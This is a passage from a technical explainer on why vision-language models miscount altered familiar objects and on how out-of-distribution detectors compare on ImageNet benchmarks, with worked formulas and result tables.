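| Logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% | 43.45% |

The illusions raise the average because their questions have yes-or-no answers and half the pictures are unaltered. Without the illusions, average accuracy is 11.4%.

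The perfect score on unmodified images shows that the models recognise the subjects and can state the usual facts about them, but not that they can count. A model can answer "four" for an ordinary dog without counting its legs. For the illusions, the researchers asked for the name and the textbook answer. When the main test asked about unaltered illusions, the same models were right only 78.02% of the time.

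Volunteers who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. Even those who saw it for only 0.2 seconds were right half the time.

Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and cut the share of predicted wrong answers, in which the models gave the usual number, from 75.70% to 35.12%. Only about half of that fall turned into correct answers. The share of other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, as the models frequently miscounted instead. "Background" also has a wider meaning here than in Waterbirds, where it is the landscape behind a bird. For some of the drawn images, the researchers changed the surroundings so much that the subject became harder to recognise.

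### Pairs of ordinary and edited images

Some VLMBias questions are also hard because they involve counting many things, such as dozens of chess pieces or the lines of a Go board. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the numbers small. It uses 554 pairs of images covering 379 subjects. Each pair has an ordinary picture and a copy in which only one count differs, such as a car with six wheels or a giraffe with five heads. The researchers checked every image by hand.

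The researchers tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Each question had four options, including the usual count and the true one. In the main runs, they switched off reasoning, the intermediate text that many models write before they answer.

The models averaged 91.6% on ordinary images and 49.5% on edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores are majority votes among 25 participants, which hide individual mistakes. The participants had also passed a trial that included edited images, so they knew to expect unusual counts. But the volunteers in the VLMBias study answered individually and still did far better than the models.

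In 77% of their errors on edited images, the models gave the usual count. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced it about 33% of the time. When the models had to supply the number themselves, their accuracy on edited images was 46.8%, so the list of options did not cause the errors.

Models missed removed parts more often than added ones, giving the usual count 64–67% of the time when the edit took a part away and 22–36% when it added parts. A missing leg leaves nothing in the picture to notice, whereas an extra tail is at least visible. But models can still miscount visible parts, as they did in VLMBias, where every animal gained a leg.

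Counting itself is part of the problem. Accuracy on edited images was 69% when the correct answer was two, but only 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall as the count rose, presumably because a model can recall that a spider has eight legs as easily as that a bird has two.

Models' accuracy also depended on the subject, at 82% for edited buildings but only 20% for edited insects and other crawling creatures. One likely reason is that real cottages vary in how many chimneys they have, while real beetles nearly always have six legs. Suppose a model's training data favour one chimney over three by 3 to 1, and four legs on a dog over five by 10,000 to 1. If the evidence in a picture favours the unusual number by 1,000 to 1 in both cases, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 99.7% for three chimneys but only 9% for five legs.

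The volunteers' answers fit this pattern. They gave the usual number of legs 34% of the time when they had 0.2 seconds to look, and therefore weak evidence, but 5% of the time when they had two seconds. The models have no such time limit, so either they extract weak evidence from a clear picture or they extract good evidence and give it too little weight.

### Is the count in there somewhere?

Vo and colleagues tested whether information about the extra leg is present inside LLaVA-OneVision, a small VLM. They made several thousand more images of mammals with four or five legs, ran them through the vision encoder, and trained a linear classifier on the outputs to tell the two groups apart. This method, called linear probing, tests what information the features contain, much as retraining the last layer did on Waterbirds.

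| Where the classifier read the features | Accuracy, four legs or five |
| --- | --- |
| Output of the vision encoder | 95.26% |
| Input to the language model | 91.24% |
| Last layer of the language model | 89.08% |
| The VLM's own answer | 49.71% |

The VLM answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, even though a classifier could separate the groups from its last layer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and that the language model overrides this evidence.

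The probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples and may have learned something other than the number of legs. The image generator added the fifth leg to every five-legged animal, and such edits can leave traces in the texture or shape of an image. A classifier that detected those traces would score just as well.

A control with plain rectangles, which have no usual number, also complicates the conclusion. The probe could tell four rectangles from five almost perfectly, but the VLM was right only 65.52% of the time. This model therefore seems to be poor at turning visual evidence into a count, even when it has no learned expectation about the number.

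*CounterCount* examines the same question by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much each patch of the image contributes to the answer. The counted parts received more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong, by 35.2% in one model and 19.6% in another. This doesn't show that low attention causes the errors, since an obvious extra head might both attract attention and be easy to count.

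Alzahrani and colleagues therefore changed the attention directly. Before softmax turns attention scores into weights, they added a constant to the score of each patch that contained the counted parts:

new score = score + ln α.

With α = 3, this triples the weight of those patches relative to the rest. If they had 10% of the attention before, they now have 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%. For some models, the researchers also hid the rest of the image from the selected parts of the network. Accuracy on edited images rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models.

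This is better evidence that attention matters, because the change adds no information about the picture. But 3.3 points is a small part of the gap, and even this gain is probably overstated, since the researchers report the best of 12 settings for each model. Vo and colleagues also found that a model can attend to the right place and still answer incorrectly. Given an Audi logo with five rings, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five but answered "four".

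### From text or from pictures?

Vo and colleagues suspect that the expectation comes mainly from text. To test this, they wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", across the top of each image, and accuracy fell by an average of 4.49 points. For two of the models, they also put the name in the question, changing "this puzzle" to "this Sudoku puzzle", and accuracy fell by 4.75 points.

Alzahrani and colleagues did the reverse, replacing the subject's name in their questions with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot". This had almost no effect on accuracy or on how often models gave the usual count. They conclude that the knowledge comes from the visual side.

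The results conflict less than the conclusions do. In VLMBias, most of the loss from naming the subject came from chess pieces, where accuracy fell by 17.53 points. Accuracy fell by about one point on logos and not at all on animals, where it was already too close to zero to fall much. CounterCount consists mostly of recognisable things such as parrots and cars, and naming a parrot adds no information if the model already recognises it.

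Neither test shows where the model learned the usual number. Hiding the name shows that the picture alone can trigger the expectation, but a model could recognise a parrot from its picture and then recall a fact about parrots that it had learned from text. Adding a name shows that words can strengthen the expectation, but they could do that even if the model had learned it from photographs. Any text at the top of an image might also distract the model, so an unrelated word would have been a useful comparison.

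The patterned grids show that a model can pick up a regularity within a single image and apply it to the one cell that breaks it. The researchers invented the patterns, so the models cannot have learned them from the web, yet 43.45% of the answers matched what the surrounding cells implied.

To separate the two sources properly, researchers would need to control the training data. For example, they could train one language model on text that never mentions how many legs animals have, connect it to images in the usual way, and compare it with an ordinary VLM.

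### What helps when someone asks the question

Besides redirecting attention, Alzahrani and colleagues separately tried three other changes that need no retraining. They blurred everything except the parts to be counted, warned the model that some images might be altered, and turned reasoning on.

| Change | Models tested | Accuracy on edited images | Share giving the usual count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
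| Blurring the context | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Warning | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Reasoning | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| Redirecting attention | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

Even with the warning, the models averaged only 53.8%. Blurring and redirecting attention also require someone to mark the relevant parts of the image first, which is nearly as much work as counting the legs. These two changes are therefore more useful for finding causes than as practical fixes.

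Instructions had even smaller effects on VLMBias. Telling models to rely only on what is visible raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. On the animal images, asking models to locate each leg before counting added only 0.67 points.

Labelled examples helped GPT-4.1 much more than o4-mini. Vo and colleagues showed each model one normal animal and one with an unusual number of legs, both labelled, before asking about a third. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 25.27%, while o4-mini's rose from 0.18% to 1.84%, and some of o4-mini's responses included doubts about whether the labels were right. When the researchers described the labels as verified and added a hint that the new animal had an unusual number of legs, GPT-4.1's accuracy reached 60.81%. But a model that has just been shown a five-legged example can guess "five" from such a hint without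 using the new picture.

With the same hint, o4-mini gave the usual number only 13.04% of the time, down from 97.25%, but its accuracy rose to just 8.30%. It gave some other wrong number in nearly four out of five cases. Even when the model stopped assuming the answer, it could not count the legs reliably, a problem that the expectation had hidden.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Three of the five models in the main VLMBias test reason before answering, and they did much better than the other two on chess pieces but not on animals or logos. Among reasoning models, accuracy on part of the test rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Longer reasoning may not have caused the drop, because models may write more when a question is hard. In 36.1% of cases, o3 wrote no reasoning.

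### Cropping, zooming and pointing

A model could also examine the relevant part of the image more closely. Vo and colleagues let o4-mini crop and enlarge images by running code, which raised its accuracy from 23.18% to 25.08%. It used these tools on only 29.66% of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions was 51.59%, but they may have been easier, since the model chose when to use the tools.

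In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) removed that choice by preparing boxes, crops, enlarged views and outlines in advance and supplying them with the question. Their test, PriVE-Bench, pairs ordinary images with edited ones in five areas, including counting, missing parts of objects and brain scans in which the tumour region comes from a different type of scan. Crops and enlarged views were available in all five areas, and the table shows the better of those two for each model.

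| Model | Better view | Change in accuracy | Change in expected wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Enlarged view | +11.8 points | −10.6 points |
| GPT-5 | Crop | +4.5 points | −4.3 points |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Enlarged view | +0.5 points | −5.8 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | Enlarged view | −0.7 points | +2.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Enlarged view | −1.4 points | +1.2 points |
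| Qwen3-VL-32B | Crop | −2.2 points | +2.9 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | Enlarged view | −5.2 points | +6.6 points |
| InternVL3.5-38B | Crop | −5.7 points | −2.8 points |

The two closed models improved, but five of the six open ones did worse even with their better view. Even enlarged views, the best of those compared for counting, lowered average counting accuracy by 3.1 points. These results are discouraging for automatic tools, because Sun and colleagues placed the crops and boxes around regions they already knew to be relevant, and a model working alone would first have to find those regions.

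PriVE-Bench's prompts deliberately mention the usual fact before asking the question, so its accuracy figures are not comparable with those in VLMBias. The changes in accuracy show whether a view helps when the prompt mentions that fact, and it might help more or less with a neutral question.

Showing the ordinary and edited images together improved the scores of seven of the eight models in PriVE-Bench, including GPT-5's by 7.8 points, but a similar comparison in VLMBias gave much worse results. When Vo and colleagues put the normal and altered versions of an animal side by side and asked whether the two animals had the same number of legs, the five models correctly answered "no" only 11.76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

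The largest gains on animals came from models trained to point. Moondream-2B, a very small VLM, can return a list of coordinates, one for each leg it finds, and the length of the list is the count. It correctly counted 74.36% of the altered animals, compared with 2.12% for the five much larger models. Molmo-72B reached 90.11% when it pointed, but it often answered without pointing. Molmo-72B and a smaller version pointed more often when asked to "Count the legs" (63% across the counting questions) than when asked "How many legs" (39%).

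The results on animals show that the pictures contain enough information for even a small model to count the legs, provided that its method requires it to find each one. But pointing is not a general solution, since Moondream got none of the patterned grids right.

### How far newer models have come

Vo and colleagues later tested two newer models on VLMBias. Grok-4 scored 17.71%, about the same as the original five, and GPT-5 scored 30.72%. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%, compared with 4.76% on animals.

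*CounterCount* tests several models from 2026. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored highest on edited images, at 64.6%, which is still about 33 points below people. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary images, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on edited ones. GPT-5.6 Luna also did worse on edited images than the best open models. Both closed models ran without reasoning, and the reasoning trial covered only four open models, so these scores do not show how well either closed model would do with reasoning.

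The 64.6% is not evidence of progress from GPT-5's 30.72%, because the two scores come from different tests. Many edits in *CounterCount* are larger than one extra leg, and its counts are mostly lower than those for a chessboard or a flag.

Public test images make later improvements harder to interpret. The VLMBias images and code are on the web, so a developer's training data may include them, even unintentionally. A model could also learn how the images were altered instead of memorizing individual answers. Every altered animal in VLMBias has exactly one extra leg, so a model could score 100% on them by adding one to the usual number, without counting. Mixing in normal animals would reveal this, because the model would report five legs on ordinary dogs.

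GPT-5's low score on animals suggests that it had learned neither the answers nor the rule behind the edits. *CounterCount* is harder to pass with a simple rule, because its edits add or remove different numbers of parts and every edited image is paired with an ordinary one. But a model could still memorise the answers once the images are public. New images made the same way would better test any model that scores well on the published ones.

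### A familiar subject with a rare variation

A five-legged dog is a different problem from a rare class such as the smew, where more photographs should help. Dogs are already very well covered in training data. A count of concepts in web data, like the one used to study CLIP, would rank them among the safest subjects, although almost none of the pictures show five legs. Collecting more photographs would mostly add four-legged dogs and could strengthen the model's expectation of four legs.

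It is unclear whether larger models have stronger expectations. In two families of open models, Vo and colleagues found the larger version gave the predicted wrong answer more often (67.94% against 52.56% in one family, and 72.31% against 58.96% in the other). They suggest that a model with more knowledge has more to fall back on. Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite in most of the model families they tested, with Gemma-3 as the exception. Larger models may have both stronger expectations and better vision, and which matters more could depend on how hard the edit is to see.

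The extra leg doesn't change the animal's class either. A classifier that only has to name the animal would be right to label the picture "dog", and the error appears only when a model is asked about the legs. This makes the image a difficult case for an OOD detector. If detectors based on the largest logit work mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing, as Dietterich and Guyer propose, they have little to detect in a five-legged dog, because all the usual features of a dog are still there.

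## The OpenOOD comparison: how detectors score unfamiliar images

Detectors can use many familiarity scores besides the largest logit. OpenOOD v1.5, the 2023 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, compares nearly 40 methods for detecting unlisted objects. About half leave the classifier unchanged and compute a score from numbers it already produces. The main test uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which labels 76.2% of the test photographs correctly.

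Each detector has to separate 45,000 ImageNet photographs from five sets of unlisted objects. The two near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21k collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The three far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (plants), Textures (surfaces and patterns), and OpenImage-O (varied photographs).

Many detectors have a setting to tune, and earlier studies often tuned it on the images they later used for testing, which makes results look too good. Zhang and colleagues tuned on unfamiliar images whose classes do not appear in the test sets.

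### Scores from the logits

The oldest of these scores is the softmax maximum, the probability of the most likely class. Two alternatives use the logits directly:

largest logit = max logitₖ

energy score = ln Σ exp(logitₖ),

where the sum runs over all classes. (Strictly, "energy" is the negative of this number, so familiar images have low energy.) Three sets of logits show how the scores differ.

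| Logits | Softmax maximum | Largest logit | Energy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 4, 4 | 96.5% | 8 | 8.04 |
| 5, 1, 1 | 96.5% | 5 | 5.04 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 33.3% | 5 | 6.10 |

Every logit in the second row is three lower than in the first, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker features, as many images in the drift experiments did, the lower logits are useful evidence that an image is unfamiliar, and both alternatives preserve that evidence.

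The third row shows where the alternatives differ. The energy score equals the largest logit minus the natural logarithm of the softmax maximum. When one class dominates, that logarithm is close to zero, so the energy score is almost the same as the largest logit. When many classes have similar logits, the energy score is higher than the largest logit, by up to ln 1,000 (about 6.9) for a thousand classes. An unlisted object that looks slightly like many listed ones can therefore get a high energy score.

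### Distances between feature vectors

ResNet-50 reduces 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so anything in the features that the last layer gives no weight has no effect on a logit score. Distance-based detectors use the feature vector itself. In the formula for the Mahalanobis distance, z is the image's feature vector and μ is the average vector of a class:

distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how features vary together. The detector scores an image by its distance to the nearest class, and a larger distance means a less familiar image.

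Suppose a network has two features that vary independently. Across images of dogs, the first averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Image | Feature vector | Ordinary distance from the dog average | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (13, 5) | 3 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 |
| B | (10, 7) | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4 |

Image A is further from the average in ordinary distance, but dogs often vary that much in the first feature. Image B is more suspicious because it is four standard deviations from the average in a feature that hardly varies among dogs.

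In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out that the formula assumes each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Real features may not fit either assumption. A common problem is that vectors differ in length. If the average dog vector is (3, 4), a photograph with vector (6, 8) has the same proportions of features but lies far from the average because its vector is twice as long.

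Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before computing the averages and distances. Both vectors above become (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between them is zero. This also discards the features' overall strength, which the logit scores depend on. Relative Mahalanobis instead subtracts the distance to the average of all training images, so that features unusual for every class count less.

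The nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. It stores the feature vectors of the training images and scores a new image by its distance to the k-th closest one, where k is a setting. With 1.2 million training images and four bytes per number, the stored vectors take up almost 10 gigabytes, whereas the Mahalanobis detector's class averages and covariance matrix need about 25 megabytes. Zhang and colleagues add that stored vectors could leak information about the training images.

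### ReAct, ASH and SCALE

Another group of detectors alters the features before the last layer computes the logits, then applies the energy score. The system can still take its label from the unaltered features, so accuracy stays the same.

ReAct caps every feature at a constant c, because unfamiliar images sometimes produce a few abnormally large features:

new feature = min(feature, c).

SCALE multiplies all the features by one number:

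new feature = feature × exp(S / S_top),

where S is the sum of all the features and S_top is the sum of the largest ones. The multiplier is higher when many features contribute to the total. One version of ASH uses the same multiplier but first sets all the smaller features to zero.

Suppose a network has four features, the predicted class gives each a weight of 1, ReAct caps each feature at 4, and the "largest" features are the top two.

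| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10, 1, 0, 0 |
| Logit with no changes | 10 | 11 |
| Logit with ReAct | 10 | 5 |
| Logit with SCALE | 41.7 | 29.9 |
| Logit with ASH | 29.2 | 29.9 |

If the features are left unchanged, a single extreme one makes the unfamiliar image score as more familiar than the familiar image. ReAct and SCALE both correct this ranking. ASH does not, because it sets the small features to zero, which removes part of the evidence that distinguishes the familiar image. ASH often works well with thousands of features instead of four, but the example shows that these methods depend on how a network spreads its evidence over its features.

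### ViM: logits plus what they leave out

ViM combines the energy score with information from the feature vector. It first finds the main directions in which the training images' features vary. It then measures r, the part of a new image's feature vector that lies outside those directions:

score = energy score − α × length of r.

The constant α puts the two terms on a similar scale. Suppose the training features vary only in the first two of three numbers and the last layer gives the third no weight. Two images with feature vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 5) then produce identical logits, and so identical energy scores, say 8.04. With α = 1, ViM scores the first image 8.04 and the second 3.04. The second image has all the usual features plus something new, which is the kind of evidence that Dietterich and Guyer's explanation leaves out.

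### Training on outliers, and training several networks

A developer who can retrain the classifier has more options. Outlier exposure adds a second set of images, called outliers, that show none of the listed classes. For these, the loss is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability:

loss = cross-entropy on labelled images + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ ln pₖ over the outliers,

where K is the number of classes and λ sets how much the outliers matter. The cat, dog and truck classifier from the first section gave "truck" a probability of 0.992 for an aeroplane. If the aeroplane were one of the outliers, that output would have a loss of 4.01, compared with 1.10 for equal probabilities, so training would push the network towards equal probabilities.

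Zhang and colleagues tested this on smaller tasks. The table shows AUROC with the softmax maximum as the score for ordinary training.

| Training classes | Test images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 88.0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 80.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Near-OOD | 83.3% | 84.8% |
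| 200 ImageNet classes | Far-OOD | 90.1% | 89.0% |

The researchers conclude that outliers help mainly when they resemble the unfamiliar images in the test. For CIFAR-100, the outliers were similar to one of the near-OOD test sets, and the gain there was large. The first edition of OpenOOD had a more serious problem, because some of its outliers came from the same classes as its test images, so a network could learn those classes directly, as in ordinary classification. Zhang and colleagues removed the overlap but did not test outlier exposure on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, because they could hardly find outliers that did not overlap with the test sets.

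An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Suppose three networks are given an image of an aeroplane. One gives "truck" a probability of 0.9, another gives "dog" 0.9 and the third gives "cat" 0.9, and each splits the rest equally between the other two classes. The average for each class is one third, so the ensemble's softmax maximum is only 33%, even though each network's is 90%.

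This works only if the networks disagree, and they may not if they have all learned the same spurious cue. Averaging the predictions of the four ImageNet classifiers that labelled empty bird feeders as "hummingbird" would have given the same wrong answer. Five networks also need about five times as much computation as one. OpenOOD's "ensemble" version of the Mahalanobis detector combines distances from several layers of a single network, rather than combining several networks, and it did worse than the ordinary version in most of the tests.

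### The 2023 results

The table gives the AUROC of the main detectors on ResNet-50, averaged over the test sets in each group. The results for SCALE, a later method, come from Yahiaoui and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Family | Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logits | Softmax maximum | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Logits | Largest logit | 76.5% | 89.6% |
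| Logits | Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Distances | Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Distances | Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Distances | Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Altered features | ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| Altered features | ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Altered features | SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| Hybrid | ViM | 72.1% | 92.7% |

The largest logit and the energy score both use the logit size that softmax discards. On far-OOD images, they beat the softmax maximum by more than four points, and altering the features adds several more. On near-OOD images, these two scores improve on the softmax maximum by no more than half a point. Of the methods in the 2023 benchmark, ASH did best on both groups, improving on the softmax maximum by 10.5 points on far-OOD images but only 2.2 on near-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gains are smaller on near-OOD images partly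 because researchers had mostly used far-OOD images to design and test their methods.

Methods that change training, such as teaching the network an additional task, did well on CIFAR but had no clear advantage on ImageNet. Augmentation was more useful. AugMix, which trains on blends of several altered versions of each photograph, wasn't designed for detection, but it raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%. It raised the near-OOD AUROC of the softmax maximum by only 1.5 points.

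### Newer networks on the same test sets

These figures are now out of date, and most of the later improvement comes from better networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test set and applies 21 detectors to eight classifiers. The table gives the lowest FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted, that any detector achieved for each of three classifiers.

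| Test set | Group | ResNet-50 | DINOv3-7B | EVA02-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist | Far-OOD | 31.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Far-OOD | 44.9% | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far-OOD | 33.7% | 22.4% | 21.2% |
| NINCO | Near-OOD | 59.4% | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | Near-OOD | 73.1% | 51.4% | 33.1% |

EVA02-L reaches an AUROC of 96.7% on NINCO and 92.7% on SSB-hard, compared with 86.5% and 78.3% for ResNet-50. Mahalanobis++ gave EVA02-L's lowest FPR@95 on NINCO, Textures and OpenImage-O, and ViM gave the lowest on the other two datasets. So feature distances, which looked weak on ResNet-50, are among the strongest approaches on EVA02-L.

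There are two reasons to discount these numbers. Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best detector for each test set, but a user has to choose a detector before knowing which unfamiliar images will arrive. Also, EVA02-L had already been trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, which is where the SSB-hard images come from, so it had probably learned features for many of these supposedly unfamiliar classes.

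DINOv3-7B offers a partial check on the effect of EVA02-L's extra labels, because it learned from about 1.7 billion unlabeled images and the researchers then trained only a linear classifier on ImageNet. It nearly matches EVA02-L on NINCO, but the share of SSB-hard images it accepts is 18 percentage points higher. This is consistent with the extra labels helping EVA02-L mainly on SSB-hard, though the two networks also differ in many other ways. DINOv3-7B may also have seen similar objects among its many training images. For both networks, an "unfamiliar" object is often one that is missing from the label list, even if the network has seen many pictures of it.

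A smaller comparison by Zhang and colleagues used the same network design, ViT-Base, for both models. One model learned from unlabelled images through DINOv2, an earlier version of the same method, and was then given a linear classifier. It beat the other model, which was trained on ImageNet labels, in every detection test, so the improvement does not come only from larger networks.

New detectors still help in some cases. The method of Yahiaoui and colleagues groups each class's training images into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of each feature in every cluster, so that each cluster has a box of feature ranges. The detector counts how many of a new image's features fall outside the box that fits it best. One version weights the counts for different classes by the classifier's probabilities. On two transformers trained on ImageNet, it reached near-OOD AUROCs of 82.3% and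 83.0%, compared with 80.1% and 79.0% for the best older detectors tested. On far-OOD images, it was slightly behind ViM with both transformers.

### Comparing an image with words

CLIP has no fixed last layer, because its classes are captions. MCM, short for maximum concept matching, applies the softmax maximum to the similarities between an image and the class names:

MCM = max exp(sₖ / τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ / τ),

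where sₖ is the similarity to class k and τ is a constant, 0.01 in the tests below. This has the same weakness as the ordinary softmax maximum. If an aeroplane's similarity is 0.24 to "truck" and 0.20 to both "dog" and "cat", MCM gives it 96.5%.

NegLabel adds a long list of words that are not classes, called negative labels. The score is the share of the total similarity that falls on the real class names:

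NegLabel = Σ exp(sₖ / τ) over the classes / Σ exp(sⱼ / τ) over the classes and the negative labels.

If the list includes "aeroplane", with a similarity of 0.29, the score falls to 0.7%. The list acts as the "anything else" label that an ordinary classifier lacks. It doesn't require training images, but someone has to choose the words.

NegLabel takes its negative labels from WordNet, a large database of English words, and keeps those least similar to the class names. Rozumnyi and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 to name 20 close relatives of each class, such as similar species. The table gives the average FPR@95 over eight VLMs. In the last column, the negative labels are the correct names of the objects in the test set, which no real user would have.

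| Test set | MCM | WordNet words | WordNet words and close relatives | Correct names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist | 41.8% | 1.2% | 5.2% | – |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 29.6% | 35.3% | – |
| Textures | 55.3% | 66.4% | 67.9% | 7.5% |
| NINCO | 60.9% | 44.9% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| SSB-hard | 78.2% | 62.3% | 57.6% | 22.9% |

WordNet's words work very well on plants. Adding close relatives improves results on both near-OOD sets but worsens them on all the far-OOD sets, partly because it adds names that resemble the real classes. On Textures, both lists do worse than no list, yet the correct names reduce the error to 7.5%. The models can therefore match these images to the right words, and the main difficulty is getting those words on the list. Users can write a good list only if they can predict what will turn up, and detectors are largely meant for cases where they can't.

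### Familiar objects in a new style

By the usual convention, a detector should accept a sketch of a dog. The tests described so far do not check this, because their familiar images are all ordinary ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran what they call full-spectrum detection, which adds three kinds of familiar image: photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise, artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes, and photographs of the same classes that other researchers collected later.

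For most detectors, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than ten points. For the softmax maximum, AUROC dropped from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD ones. A new style can weaken a network's features just as an unlisted object can, so a detector that relies on feature strength confuses the two.

One of the methods, MOS, which sorts the classes into broad groups, lost only about seven points, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best near-OOD result, 69.7%, came from a network trained with AugMix and the SHE detector, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class. CLIP did much better than a network trained on ImageNet at separating far-OOD images in this setting, but its results on near-OOD images were mixed.

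It is debatable whether a detector should always accept these images. The classifier's accuracy on all the familiar images together is only 54.4%, so a perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all of them even though the classifier mislabels nearly half. Someone who wants correct labels might prefer that the detector flag some of these images. Zhang and colleagues object that a system which withholds labels from flagged images would also lose many correct labels.

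The best detector depends on which of these goals matters more. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, split the familiar images into those the classifier labelled correctly and those it mislabelled, then measured how well each detector separated the groups. One detector, GRAM, checks whether features in many layers of the network occur together in the usual way. The table gives AUROC across 56 versions of ResNet-50.

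| Detector | Unfamiliar against correctly labelled | Unfamiliar against mislabelled | Correctly labelled against mislabelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax maximum | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

The softmax maximum is good at finding probable mistakes but often confuses a difficult photograph of a listed class with an unlisted object. GRAM is no better than guessing at finding mistakes, but it separates unlisted objects from familiar ones equally well whether or not the classifier has labelled the familiar ones correctly. Ordinary AUROC combines these abilities in one number, so a rise in it may come partly from a classifier that makes fewer mistakes on familiar images.

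### Why no detector wins everywhere

The ranking of detectors changes with the network and its training images. The next table gives near-OOD AUROC for six detectors in three settings. The first two columns are from Zhang and colleagues, and the last is from Yahiaoui and colleagues.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax maximum | 88.0% | 76.0% | 73.5% |
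| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 55.4% | 79.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 77.0% | 80.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 71.1% | 74.1% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.2% | 53.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 72.1% | 77.0% |

A different detector scores best in each column. ASH is the best of the six on one network and the worst on the other two. On Swin-T, another transformer, its near-OOD AUROC was 46.5%, so it rated an unfamiliar image as more familiar than a familiar one slightly more than half the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers had fitted most detectors to convolutional networks. ASH's multiplier may also contribute to the problem. It compares sums of features, which makes sense in a ResNet because ReLU leaves no negative features, but in a transformer positive and negative features can cancel out.

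These comparisons change several things at once. Krumpl and colleagues used one design (ResNet-50) and one set of training photographs (ImageNet), and varied only the training recipe, such as the loss, augmentation and length of training. They tested 21 detectors on the 56 resulting networks, using OpenOOD's five test sets plus handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and a set of artificial images.

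Contrary to a common assumption, a more accurate classifier is not always better at detecting unfamiliar images. Among networks less accurate than the standard ResNet-50, the more accurate ones tended to be better at detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and AUROC. Many of these networks were trained on adversarial images, which lowers accuracy. Among networks more accurate than the standard ResNet-50, the correlation was −0.08, so extra accuracy no longer brought better detection, though the correlation is too weak to conclude that accuracy itself does much harm.

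Some training recipes cause problems for particular detectors. MixUp, for example, blends two photographs and their labels, so the network learns to give less extreme outputs. Krumpl and colleagues found that recipes of this kind make the largest logits of different images more alike. The logits of familiar and unfamiliar images then overlap more, and scores that rely on the size of logits or features become less reliable. ReAct is affected because its cap on features helps only if unfamiliar images still produce abnormally large ones.

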